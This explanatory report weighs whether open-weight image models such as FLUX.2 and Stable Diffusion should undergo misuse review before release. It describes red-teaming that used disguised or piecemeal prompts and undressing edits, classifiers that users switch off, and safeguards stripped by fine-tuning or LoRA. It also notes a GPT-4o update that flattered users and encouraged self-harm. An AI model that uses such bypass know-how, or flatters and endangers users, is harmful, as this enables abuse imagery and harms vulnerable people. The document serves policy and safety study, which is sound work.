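# Should open-weight image models be reviewed for misuse before release?

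## What an open-weight image model is, and what a review before release would be

An open-weight image model generates or edits pictures, and anyone can download, run and change its trained parameters, called weights. The best-known families are Stable Diffusion, from the London company Stability AI, and FLUX, from the German company Black Forest Labs. Artists, designers and researchers use them widely, but other people use them to make sexual images of children and of real adults who have not consented. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes modified open-weight models as the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A pre-release misuse review assesses how people could abuse such a model. It takes place before the weights go online, and its result can change the release.

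### How an image model works

Most leading systems have the same main parts, which *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into lists of numbers. A neural network, usually a diffusion transformer, then turns random noise into a compressed version of a picture that fits those numbers, and a decoder converts it into pixels. Working on the compressed version saves a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this approach, and Stable Diffusion is based on it.

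Training in the current style, flow matching, goes as follows. The training program takes a compressed picture *x* and blends it with random noise *ε*:

zₜ = (1 − t)x + tε

Here *t* runs from 0, the clean picture, to 1, pure noise. The network receives the blend, the value of *t* and a caption, and predicts *ε − x*, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. After each prediction, the program adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error. Once the predictions are good, the program can run the process in reverse, starting from pure noise and repeatedly taking a small step against the predicted direction. In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues pooled 168 million captioned images and used 250 steps to generate each picture.

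An editing model takes an existing picture along with a written instruction. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that does this and can also generate from text alone when there is no picture. In one demonstration, the model starts from a photograph of a woman and follows three typed instructions to remove an object from her face, move her to a street in Freiburg and cover the scene in snow. She remains recognisable throughout. The example is harmless, but it shows why editing matters for misuse, because the model placed a person's likeness in new scenes using one photograph and no extra training.

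The weights are the numbers set during training. Zeng and colleagues' i1 model has 3 billion of them, and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 [dev] has 32 billion. Anyone with the weights and the short code that runs them can produce whatever the developer can. Most leading developers keep their training pictures and training code private, but Zeng and colleagues published weights, data and code, which makes i1 "fully open". Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that most models people call "open source" are only open-weight. With only the weights, an outside reviewer can test what a model produces but cannot directly see the pictures it learned from.

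### Publishing weights and running a service

Two releases from 2022, compared by Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, show the difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights. In April OpenAI released DALL-E 2 on its own servers and required users to register. It filtered their prompts and the finished pictures, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating the system. In August Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0, with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier that blocked sexual pictures. Anyone who had downloaded the model could switch the classifier off. Researchers also got some sexual content past DALL-E 2's safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used the model at scale to make intimate images of particular individuals.

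The classifier failed because it was a separate program that ran alongside the weights. Black Forest Labs still ships filters with FLUX.2 [dev], and the licence requires users to run filters or check outputs by hand, according to the model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*. No technical measure enforces this contractual duty on a user's own computer.

A company that runs an image model as a service can also see what its customers do with it, while a publisher of weights can see only download counts and possibly a watermark on an image that surfaces later.

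A developer cannot fully recall an open-weight model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its chatbot model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights OpenAI published and could not have withdrawn in the same way. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot fully withdraw all copies of an image model if a flaw comes to light after release. Conditions on downloading are also hard to maintain. On the official page, *FLUX.2-dev*, Black Forest Labs asks users to share contact details and accept the licence before they get the files. Another company, Unsloth, has republished the unmodified weights under the same licence on a page where users can download them without this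 step.

A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back afterward. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes the developer's actions before release more important. The same freedom also brings the benefits, since outsiders can inspect the model and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. A company that keeps its weights private may still run a careless service. In late December 2025, users of Grok, the hosted system from Elon Musk's company xAI, used its image editor on a large scale to make intimate images without consent.

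### Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants better pictures of livestock and trains the model on photographs of cows. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and the training program has to keep extra numbers in memory for each one, so a model with billions of weights requires expensive hardware.

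Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, and users of image models later took it up. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA leaves *W* frozen and adds a correction:

W′ = W + BA

*B* has size *d×r* and *A* has size *r×k*, where the rank *r* is small. The product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*, but it can change the layer's behaviour in only *r* independent directions. *B* starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model. The method rests on the hypothesis that the change a new task requires is much simpler than the model itself. In some of Hu and colleagues' tests on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, a rank of one or two was enough.

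If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 16, the full matrix contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. *B* and *A* contain 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is about 0.8% of the full matrix. At two bytes per number, the correction for this layer takes up roughly 260 kilobytes, compared with 34 megabytes for the layer itself.

The method saves more storage than memory. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores a customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, a factor of 10,000. Memory use during training fell only from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, because the frozen weights still have to be held in memory. This is no great obstacle for image models of ordinary size. Hawkins and colleagues found adapters trained on as few as 20 images, and guides with a stated training time of about 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a home computer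 can have. By comparison, Zeng and colleagues used more than 700,000 hours of processor time in their experiments in building a base model. Once a developer has built a model with the general ability to make pictures, one person can add a subject or a style to it in an evening.

The result, a LoRA adapter, is a small file that its maker can share separately from the base model. Users can add an adapter or swap it for another. People will therefore end up running many different models, and tests of the published weights alone cover only one of them.

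### Two kinds of abusive image

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) defines non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as intimate imagery of an adult that someone produces or shares without that person's consent. The adult must be real and identifiable. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depicts the sexual abuse of anyone under eighteen. Consent is irrelevant because a child cannot give it. Some legal definitions of CSAM do not require a real child, so a sexual picture of an invented child may well be CSAM even though a similar picture of an invented adult is not NCII.

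The law is older and stricter for CSAM. Mai and colleagues compare two jurisdictions, and for AI-generated images their findings come to this:

| Is it a crime to… | CSAM, England and Wales | CSAM, US federal law | NCII, England and Wales | NCII, US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| make it | yes | yes | yes | no |
| possess it | yes | in part | no | no |
| distribute it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
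| make a tool for producing it | yes | no | yes | no |

The American entries for CSAM need qualifying because the Supreme Court held in 2002 that the Constitution protects purely synthetic images unless they are obscene or show an actual, identifiable child. Congress rewrote the statute the following year to comply with the ruling. Some US states go further than federal law on both kinds of image.

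The harms also differ. NCII injures a particular person whose face or body others recognise. CSAM can do the same to a real child, but Mai and colleagues describe wider damage. They say that models trained on abuse images revictimise the survivors in those images, and that the output normalises extreme violence. This harm can occur even if nobody recognises the child in the new picture.

A tester can see that a picture is sexual but cannot tell from it whether the adult shown consented. Consent is not in question with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but a tester who produces it may commit a crime. England and Wales passed a legal defence for approved testers in 2026, but it is not yet in operation, and the United States has no equivalent.

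### From developer to user

Kamachee and colleagues map the supply chain for video models, and image models are distributed the same way. A developer trains a model and uploads it to a hosting site such as Hugging Face or Civitai. Other people download it, fine-tune it and upload their adapters, which others modify further. App makers build some of these versions into simple products, including "nudify" apps that make a person in a photograph appear nude. Customers need no technical skill to use these apps, and users who have the skill can run the models at home instead.

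There are few developers of capable models and few large hosting sites, which is why Kamachee and colleagues call both bottlenecks. Far more people make adapters. Civitai reported that its users trained 446,000 adapters on the site in 2024, for all kinds of purposes. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants that depict identifiable people. A review before release applies only to the developer, before any copies are in circulation. Hosting sites can act later and repeatedly, but only on what people upload to them.

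The ability to produce abusive images is sometimes split across files. Mai and colleagues describe someone combining a general editing model with an adapter for one individual's likeness, neither of which is an abuse generator alone. A reviewer of the editing model would have to consider what it could do with additions that do not yet exist.

### Forms a review could take

The weakest form of review is a developer testing its own model. The company picks the attacks, reads the results and decides whether to release the model, and outsiders learn only what it chooses to publish.

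A developer can also pay outside testers. Before releasing the five open-weight models of the FLUX.2 family, Black Forest Labs hired the firm Cinder to red-team them by trying to make them produce NCII and CSAM. Cinder used nearly 4,000 prompts, some with uploaded photographs, and tested early, intermediate and final versions. It ran the same evaluation on rival open-weight models to estimate marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as how much a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Black Forest Labs adjusted its training in response and then approved the releases. This was a real review because its findings fed into the decision, but the company set the scope and made the decision itself. The evaluation also did not test the models after fine-tuning or with a LoRA adapter.

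An independent advisory board would choose its own tests and give its opinion to the developer, the public or both. The developer could still release the model against the board's advice, with some damage to its reputation. One such board, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, has advised on life-science research for two decades.

The strongest form of review is a licensing requirement, which makes it unlawful to publish the weights until an authority has approved their release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) states the principle that would underlie such a rule: release should depend on concrete, testable safety criteria, and a model that cannot be released safely must not be released.

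Besides approval or refusal, a review in any of these forms could lead to more safety training or a staged release. Kamachee and colleagues describe a staged release in which the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, then lets customers fine-tune it on the company's servers, and publishes the weights only after watching what people do with it.

Whether an image model should be reviewed for misuse before its weights go online is a separate question from who decides what happens after the review. The first depends on how much abuse the release would add, whether tests can detect the danger in advance, and what would be lost by delaying the release. The decision after the review could rest with the developer, an adviser whom the developer may overrule, or an authority that can forbid publication. Someone could consistently hold that every capable image model needs testing and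 still want the developer to decide, for instance because they distrust state control over publishing.

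## The case for a required independent review and the case against it

Hardly anyone has proposed requiring an outside board to approve image models before their weights are released, but two groups have proposed something close. Child-protection campaigners want compulsory testing of image generators, though a British amendment to require it left the assessment to the companies themselves. Some AI governance researchers want outside standards for open-weight releases, but their concern is language models, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The strongest argument for review combines points from both groups. Opponents of review also differ among themselves, and some accept part of what the campaigners want.

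### The campaign for compulsory testing

On 2 March 2026 the House of Lords debated whether British law should require companies to check their AI services for misuse. Baroness Kidron, an independent member, moved amendment 209 to the Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment, as worded in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, covered any "provider of an online service". Each provider would have had to assess the risk of people using its service to make child sexual abuse material. A provider that found a risk would have had to report it to the communications regulator, Ofcom, within two working days and agree on steps to reduce it. Companies outside the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on internet platforms, would have dealt with the National Crime Agency instead. An earlier version, in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), would have let the agency fine such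 a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

The bill already permitted testing. Under the plan in the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers can approve developers and charities to test whether a model produces CSAM. Kidron replied that "permission is not enough", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, wanted a duty to check models "before they are released to the public". The House rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121. UK Parliament's voting record, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), lists 139 of the 145 who voted against it as Labour, the governing party.

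Amendment 209 fell short of independent review because each company would have assessed itself. It might also have missed some open-weight developers, since a company that only uploads model weights is not obviously providing an online service. Kidron did have open-weight models in mind. When she moved the earlier version in November 2025, she cited reports that people were using Stable Diffusion to make CSAM and that its training data contained CSAM.

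The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to remove it, calls in *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) for "mandatory pre-market assessment" of AI systems and independent scrutiny during development. It also offers to help with the testing. This comes close to outside review of image models, but the charity does not propose a board with the power to forbid a release.

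Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that 78% of 2,204 British adults surveyed agreed that AI companies should have to test for harms before releasing products. As the charity describes it, the question didn't mention open weights, outside reviewers or any cost, so the result shows little about support for a licensing board.

### The proposal for tiered release

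Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, governance researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the decision to release open-weight models now "rests solely on the judgment of their developers". Their main example is OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose release the company delayed in July 2025 for more safety testing. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the result was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have judged their releases safe too, but outsiders "can only take their word for it".

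Özcan and colleagues also object to comparing new models with existing ones, which they call a moving target. The objection also applies to image models, because Black Forest Labs compared FLUX.2 with rival open-weight models before approving it. If every developer may publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the accepted level of danger can rise with each release even though no single decision looks reckless.

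They propose safeguards that are harder to remove, better preparation for misuse, and shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models. They present this partly as a way to protect openness, because startups, teachers and independent researchers benefit from open weights, and one disaster could turn the public against publishing them.

*Beyond the Binary*, a longer paper that the same three researchers finished in July 2025 and posted in February 2026, describes the levels of access:

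| Level | What users receive | Models it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | the weights, for anyone | most systems |
| Verified access | the weights, for credentialed researchers only | advanced models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific benefit |
| Sandbox | use of the model without its weights | models that researchers need to study but that are too risky to hand over |
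| No release | nothing | models that nobody can release safely |

The precedents for verified access are medical databases such as UK Biobank, which shares health data only with approved researchers. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the risk thresholds and document the test methods. The paper gives the "safety case" as an example of a suitable method, in which the developer makes a precise claim about the model's safety, supplies evidence and explains how the evidence supports the claim. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would help write the threat scenarios.

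Under the paper's proposal, developers would assess their own models against the shared standards, which might begin as voluntary commitments and later become law. The paper gives no numerical thresholds and proposes no single board to assign each model to a level.

The paper also does not discuss image models, and its levels would need changes to fit them. It ties danger to general capability, but a small, old image model can be more useful to an abuser than a large, new one if only the new model's developer removed sexual pictures from the training data. A threshold for image models would therefore have to measure how much work it takes to get abusive pictures from a model. The middle levels also suit laboratories better than the artists and hobbyists who run image models at home. Few of them have research credentials, and a sandbox would give them roughly what a hosted service already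 does.

### The argument for review

Put together, the campaigners' and researchers' claims give this argument:

1. A developer cannot take back published weights.
2. Publishing a capable image model without effective safeguards foreseeably helps some people make NCII and CSAM.
3. The people in those pictures bear the harm. They did not agree to the risk, and the developer does not pay for it.
4. The developer currently decides alone, without a shared standard, and outsiders cannot check the decision.
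5. Nobody should be the only judge of an irreversible decision that imposes serious costs on others.
6. Testing and safeguards before release can prevent enough harm to justify their cost.

Therefore, an independent reviewer should assess the model before publication, and the developer should have to act on the result.

The foreseeability of misuse answers the objection that developers are not to blame for what strangers do. Kamachee and colleagues write that developers who publish capable video models without data curation or later safeguards "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm". They base this on what happened with image models after 2022. Developers in 2022 could perhaps say they did not expect the misuse, but those who publish similar models today have seen how people used the earlier ones. Kamachee and colleagues also found that outsiders can learn little about safeguards.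 They asked the developers of ten popular open-weight video models for more information about theirs and received one brief reply.

In the Lords debate, one peer described a 16-year-old boy who had contacted the helpline Childline. Someone claiming to be a girl his age had made fake sexual images of him and threatened to send them to his friends unless he paid £200. The peer did not say what tool the blackmailer had used, so the case isn't evidence about open-weight models in particular. But if the blackmailer used a downloaded model, its developer would probably never hear of the boy, and its accounts would not reflect the harm to him.

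Another peer argued that a legal duty to assess risks would help groups of parents claim damages. A review could then be useful even when it failed to stop a bad release, because a court could compare what the developer did with what the duty required.

Supporters also think criminal law takes effect too late. "A risk is something that can be mitigated. A harm is something already done," Kidron told the Lords, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The delay is worse with open weights because convicting one user doesn't remove the copies that other people hold.

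Laws against purpose-built abuse tools also leave a gap. The Crime and Policing Bill made it an offence to supply a generator designed for CSAM, but most people who misuse image models start with a general one. Lord Russell of Liverpool called the purpose-built generators the tip of the iceberg and said of the rest: "It is all the other ones that are doing the damage." England's Children's Commissioner, who represents children's interests, wanted to close the gap through criminal law, and the office's *CCo Parliamentary Briefing Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) supports an amendment covering every image generator capable of making CSAM. That would go further than a review, because the law would cover any tool that could make CSAM, whatever its developer had done to prevent misuse.

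### The argument against review

The opposing argument also starts from claims that many people on the other side would accept:

1. An image model is a general tool with many lawful uses.
2. The wrong lies in making or sharing an abusive picture. The people responsible are those who do this, remove safeguards or build tools for the purpose.
3. The law can reach those people without controlling the publication of general models.
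4. A compulsory review weighs more heavily on small developers than on large ones.
5. A body that can stop the publication of image software will end up ruling on lawful expression.
6. Reviewers in one country cannot stop publication in another, or remove models already in circulation.
7. The state should restrict publication only if it has good evidence that this will prevent more harm than it causes, and it lacks that evidence.

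Therefore, the law should punish abusers and ban purpose-built tools, and developers should remain free to publish general models.

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, has set out the most detailed view of who should be responsible for misuse. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) support a European ban on AI systems that make sexualised deepfakes without consent, but only if the systems lack adequate safeguards. They argue that someone who builds on a published model and removes its protections should be liable, not the original developer. No developer can guarantee that nobody will get around a safeguard, so they argue that liability for every conceivable misuse would punish careful developers along with careless ones. They also fear it would damage open-source AI.

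However, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann want safeguards in both the underlying model and the program that handles prompts, and they want providers to test them regularly. Their brief is good support for limiting what developers are responsible for after release, but it gives much less support to the view that developers need not examine their models at all.

The concern that review will restrict lawful expression is stronger for image models than for most software. A model that can draw nude adults can illustrate an anatomy lesson, imitate a classical painting or make lawful erotica. A reviewer cannot test for consent, so the only remedy is to weaken the model's ability to draw nudity, which affects lawful pictures too. Once a review body exists, governments may also press it to consider political satire or religious offence. This prediction is weaker if the law defines the reviewer's task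 narrowly, because a body that may consider only CSAM has much less room to expand its role than one that may consider "harm".

Fixed costs would make a required review harder for small developers. If a review takes two months and requires a legal team, a company with hundreds of staff can absorb it, while a university group may decide not to publish. Public authorities would also have more work. The Home Office minister, Lord Hanson of Flint, argued in November 2025 that Kidron's proposal would place "unmanageable and unnecessary operational burdens" on Ofcom and the National Crime Agency, and would create legal uncertainty by duplicating the Online Safety Act. In March he preferred to bring more AI services under that act. Kidron answered that officials had told her the government's own amendment would cover only chatbots.

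A peer who accepted a duty in principle asked what objective standard a company's assessment would have to meet, and what would happen if the assessment was superficial. Without a standard, careless companies would just fill in a form while careful ones did expensive work. This objection applies more to self-assessment than to independent review, but an independent reviewer would also need a standard.

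The best-known official statement against restrictions is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy. NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time". Instead, the government should collect evidence, compare it with thresholds it had set for particular risks, and act if a threshold was crossed. NTIA warned that restrictions would make advanced models harder to study, slow safety research and push investment abroad. It also noted that risks would persist if other countries did not impose similar restrictions, and that some commenters thought the First Amendment protected the sharing of weights.

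The Open Technology Institute, part of the Washington think tank New America, urged the agency to judge open models by their marginal risk and to support a strong open-source sector (Open Technology Institute, 2024). Hugging Face, which also sent comments, describes its position as "responsible openness", a phrase consistent with either supporting or opposing required review.

NTIA's report supports opponents of image-model review less than its headline recommendation suggests. The report covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and it acknowledged that people were making NCII and CSAM with much smaller ones. NTIA's chapter on social harms, *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, concluded that open models increased the marginal risk of both kinds of abuse relative to closed models and older technology. At the time, no open-weight text-to-image model had more than 10 billion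 parameters, a size that FLUX.2 [dev] now far exceeds.

The agency recommended that the government define which models should be tested before their weights become widely available, and that the results be made public where possible. The government could follow this advice by requiring an outside review of image models while leaving the release decision to the developer.

### Where the two sides part

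A simple comparison shows how the factual disagreements combine. Let *H* be the harm that new image models would add if nobody reviewed them independently, after whatever testing their developers do anyway. Let *C* be the full cost of review, including the value of good models that it delays or blocks. Three fractions determine how much of *H* a review would prevent: *e*, the share that comes from developers who obey the rule; *d*, the share of that harm which tests would reveal in advance; and *s*, the share of the revealed harm which safeguards or a refusal would prevent for good. Review is worthwhile if

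e × d × s × H > C

Suppose, for illustration, that each fraction is 0.6. The review would then prevent 0.216, or about a fifth, of the added harm. If any fraction is close to zero, the review prevents almost nothing, even if the others are high.

The size of *H* is disputed because capable models are already in circulation. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. They say obstacles that stop only some abusers still reduce harm by sparing some victims, and that the argument rests on a mistaken view of how people adopt new technology. NTIA's finding that open models add risk does not settle the matter, because NTIA compared open models as a group with closed ones. A reviewer has to judge how much risk one more open model adds to those people can already download. That added risk may be very small for another generator of ordinary quality but large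 for the first good open-weight model with a new ability, such as realistic editing from a single photograph.

Misuse is difficult to predict before a model's release because people build on the model afterward. In September 2022, a month after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.0, other developers released DreamBooth, a method for teaching such a model a particular person's appearance from three to five pictures. A reviewer in August could not have tested the two together. That reviewer could, however, have checked the training data and found a large amount of pornography. A review before release can be useful if most later misuse stems from problems that reviewers can find this way. If misuse depends mainly on what others invent afterward, reviewers will approve some dangerous models and block some harmless ones.

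People disagree about lasting safeguards partly because they define success differently. The Internet Watch Foundation wants tests to ensure that nobody can adapt a system to generate CSAM. Taken literally, that standard would ban all open-weight image models, because Kamachee and colleagues report that enough fine-tuning can always teach a model to make sexual images, even when its developer filtered the training data. AlgorithmWatch's standard is less strict. It protects developers whose safeguards users can bypass only "with considerable effort". But with open weights, one skilled person can make that effort and share the result with everyone. Özcan and colleagues count hundreds of versions of gpt-oss from which users have stripped the safeguards. A realistic standard would have to account for how quickly a stripped version would appear and how easily other people could find it.

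Enforcing a review across borders raises a similar problem. A British or European rule would bind developers with a business there, but a company elsewhere could publish its weights on a foreign site. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that standards therefore need international agreement. Opponents conclude that a national review would mostly burden law-abiding developers. Supporters can answer that few companies make capable image models and most want customers in large markets, so even an incomplete rule might cover many of these models.

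When the two sides argue about the value of openness, opponents of required review tend to picture a refusal to allow publication, while supporters picture a two-week test followed by approval. NTIA lists the benefits of open weights for artists, small businesses and researchers who look for bias. A refusal would destroy many of those benefits, but a two-week test would destroy few. The two sides disagree more seriously over whether a regime that starts with short tests would continue to require only those.

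Both sides can also appeal to the life sciences, where governments have had outside experts review dangerous research. Supporters see this as proof that scientists can accept such oversight without giving up open publication. Opponents judge it by whether the reviewers recognised dangerous work in time and changed what happened to it. The comparison is loose, because pathogen research takes place in a limited number of laboratories and the feared accident is rare but enormous, while image abuse is common and each picture usually harms one person or a few. Reviewers of image models would therefore have far more evidence about past misuse than biologists have about engineered pandemics, but a single correct decision would prevent much less harm.

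People who agreed on all these facts would still disagree on moral questions, including how much responsibility a developer bears for other people's crimes. AlgorithmWatch places liability on whoever removes the safeguards, while Kamachee and colleagues stress what the developer could foresee. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a court can hold the abuser fully responsible for a picture and the developer may still have had a duty to take precautions before publishing the tool.

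More fundamentally, people disagree about whether benefits to many users can outweigh serious injuries to people who never agreed to the risk. Kerry Smith, who runs the Internet Watch Foundation, rejects that trade-off: "Advances in technology should never come at the expense of a child's safety". NTIA would have the government intervene only when the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. Someone who holds Smith's principle will reject the inequality above as a way to decide, because no value of *C* could justify a preventable injury to a child. But applied without exception, the principle would also count against cameras and the internet, so even its supporters need to say how much prevention is enough.

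NTIA and *Beyond the Binary* disagree about who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is incomplete. NTIA put it on those who want restrictions, partly because a ban would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence they need. *Beyond the Binary* puts it on those who want to publish, because release is irreversible. Setting up a licensing authority may also be hard to reverse.

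## What developers and hosting sites already do

Some people favor a middle course between letting an outside board block releases and leaving developers unaccountable. They want developers to test and safeguard their models to a published standard, and hosting sites to remove abusive versions that other people upload. This approach keeps the state out of decisions about lawful pictures, but it relies on companies choosing to do the work, and by their own accounts some have done far more than others.

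### Thorn's standard

The most developed standard is Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024). Thorn, an American charity that builds tools for finding CSAM, wrote it with the non-profit All Tech Is Human and several companies, including Stability AI, Hugging Face and Civitai. It covers CSAM, though it encourages readers to consider how the same measures might apply to NCII.

A company should keep CSAM out of its training data. If it plans to publish the weights, it should also try not to train the same model on both pictures of children and adult sexual content. Image models can combine things they learned separately, so a model trained on no abuse images may still be able to make one. The company should red-team the model throughout development and use the failures to improve it.

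Under Thorn's standard, a company should assess before release whether its model can produce CSAM. If it can, the company should hold the model back until it has fixed the problem. If no fix is practical, the company should offer the model only as a hosted service, where it can filter prompts and nobody can download the weights. The standard therefore rules out publishing some models, but the developer applies this rule to itself.

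Because producing CSAM in a test may be a crime, Thorn suggests indirect methods. Testers can check separately whether a model can depict adult sexual content and realistic children, then judge how well it combines concepts. They can also connect the model to a classifier that returns only a score, so no picture appears.

Stability AI uses adult nudity as an indicator in this way. In its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, the company says it stress-tested all its models and found no CSAM-related problems. A British police unit also tried Stable Diffusion 3 before its release and could not generate CSAM with it. The results are encouraging, but Stability AI does not say how many prompts it used or what it counted as a problem, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the test was.

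*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) lists eleven companies that have promised to follow Thorn's principles and report their progress, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Stability AI and Civitai. Hugging Face helped write the standard but is not on the list, and neither are Black Forest Labs, Alibaba or Tencent. Black Forest Labs does say its safeguards incorporate Thorn's guidance, and the video company Runway calls the principles an industry standard in *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026).

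Thorn did not audit the companies' answers, and it compared them with a company's promises only if the company agreed. Some companies that agreed had obvious gaps. The French company Mistral AI, which relies on Black Forest Labs for image generation, had not confirmed what its supplier did to prevent CSAM. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, had not started red-teaming.

After the first year, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) concluded that "independent evaluation matters" because outside testers notice things that internal teams miss. It also found that hosting sites did not consistently assess models before accepting them. Thorn has since worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on a safety protocol that adds new practices to the original ones. A working group at IEEE, an engineering association, is turning the principles into a formal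 recommended practice and voted in September 2025 to put its draft to a ballot. If adopted, the recommended practice would not by itself be binding.

### The review of FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs has published a fairly detailed account of how it reviewed its FLUX.2 models. These were FLUX.2 [dev] and four smaller, faster models called FLUX.2 [klein], which have 4 to 9 billion parameters and suit home computers. The company filtered nudity and pornography out of the training data and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress harmful images they might still produce.

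Cinder, the outside testing firm, asked directly for an abusive picture in some of its roughly 3,800 prompts. In others, it disguised the request or assembled it from parts that looked harmless. Cinder also tested editing by giving the models existing pictures and asking for abusive changes, such as undressing the person shown.

People graded the results, classing a picture as potential NCII based on factors such as whether an undressed person was still identifiable. For potential CSAM, they looked at apparent age, nudity anywhere in the picture and other sexual or abusive features. They also recorded how a model avoided producing an abusive picture, such as by ignoring the prompt or cropping the image, and the company used these notes to refine its training.

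The final versions failed 77% to 98% less often than earlier ones. This is good evidence that testing during development is useful, because the developer could still change the model in response. The [klein] models had the fewest failures, which is important because the company expects them to be the ones people use most on their own machines.

According to Black Forest Labs, the five models also had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including some that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had developed or funded. Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0 did worst. However, Black Forest Labs published each model's failure rate only as a proportion of Hunyuan's. A model with a tenth of Hunyuan's rate would fail on one prompt in 20 if Hunyuan failed on half of them, but on one in 500 if Hunyuan failed on one in 50. That difference matters when deciding whether a model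 is safe enough to publish. The comparison was also uneven, because models that could not both generate and edit pictures faced only one kind of attack.

After the tests, the company released all five models, under two kinds of licence:

| Model | Licence | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev] | non-commercial | free personal and research use |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B Base and 9B | non-commercial | free personal and research use |
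| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base and 4B | Apache 2.0 | almost any use, including commercial |

The two smallest models use Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that has no list of forbidden uses and does not require users to run filters. The company therefore relied most on the safeguards inside those models. Further tests with Cinder suggested that ordinary moderation could catch nearly all the remaining failures in FLUX.2, but an abuser running the model at home has no reason to turn moderation on.

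Black Forest Labs commissioned the test and published the results itself in February 2026, but did not state what failure rate would have stopped a release. Thorn's standard defines a safety assessment as a check against criteria set in advance. Without a stated threshold, readers cannot tell whether any of the five models came close to failing.

The company acknowledges that it did not run tests with fine-tuning or LoRA adapters. This is a serious gap, since modified versions account for much of the misuse. The company expects its safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power that an abuser needs, which is plausible but untested. It also expects hosting sites to remove abusive adapters, which depends on other companies.

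### What other developers report

Ideogram, a Canadian company, has also published the weights of an image model, Ideogram 4. The company's short, undated document *Safety* describes safeguards similar to those in FLUX.2. Ideogram filtered several categories of sexual content out of the training images, then trained the model further to make such output less likely, even when a prompt asks for it. The code that runs the model can also send each prompt and generated image to Hive, a content-moderation company, for checking.

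Users have to set up these checks themselves. The model still works without them, although Ideogram calls this "not a supported deployment configuration". Unlike Black Forest Labs, Ideogram gives no test results and mentions no red-teaming or outside tester. It refers only to sexual and unsafe content in general, without naming NCII or CSAM. Its safeguards may be as good as those in FLUX.2, but the document doesn't give enough information to tell.

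The Chinese company Alibaba published even less about Wan 2.1, its open-weight video model. In the technical report, Alibaba says it scored all the training data for sexual content and filtered out inappropriate material, but gives no further detail. Kamachee and colleagues asked the company to explain and got no answer. They doubt the filtering was a strong safeguard, because Wan became popular for making sexual videos.

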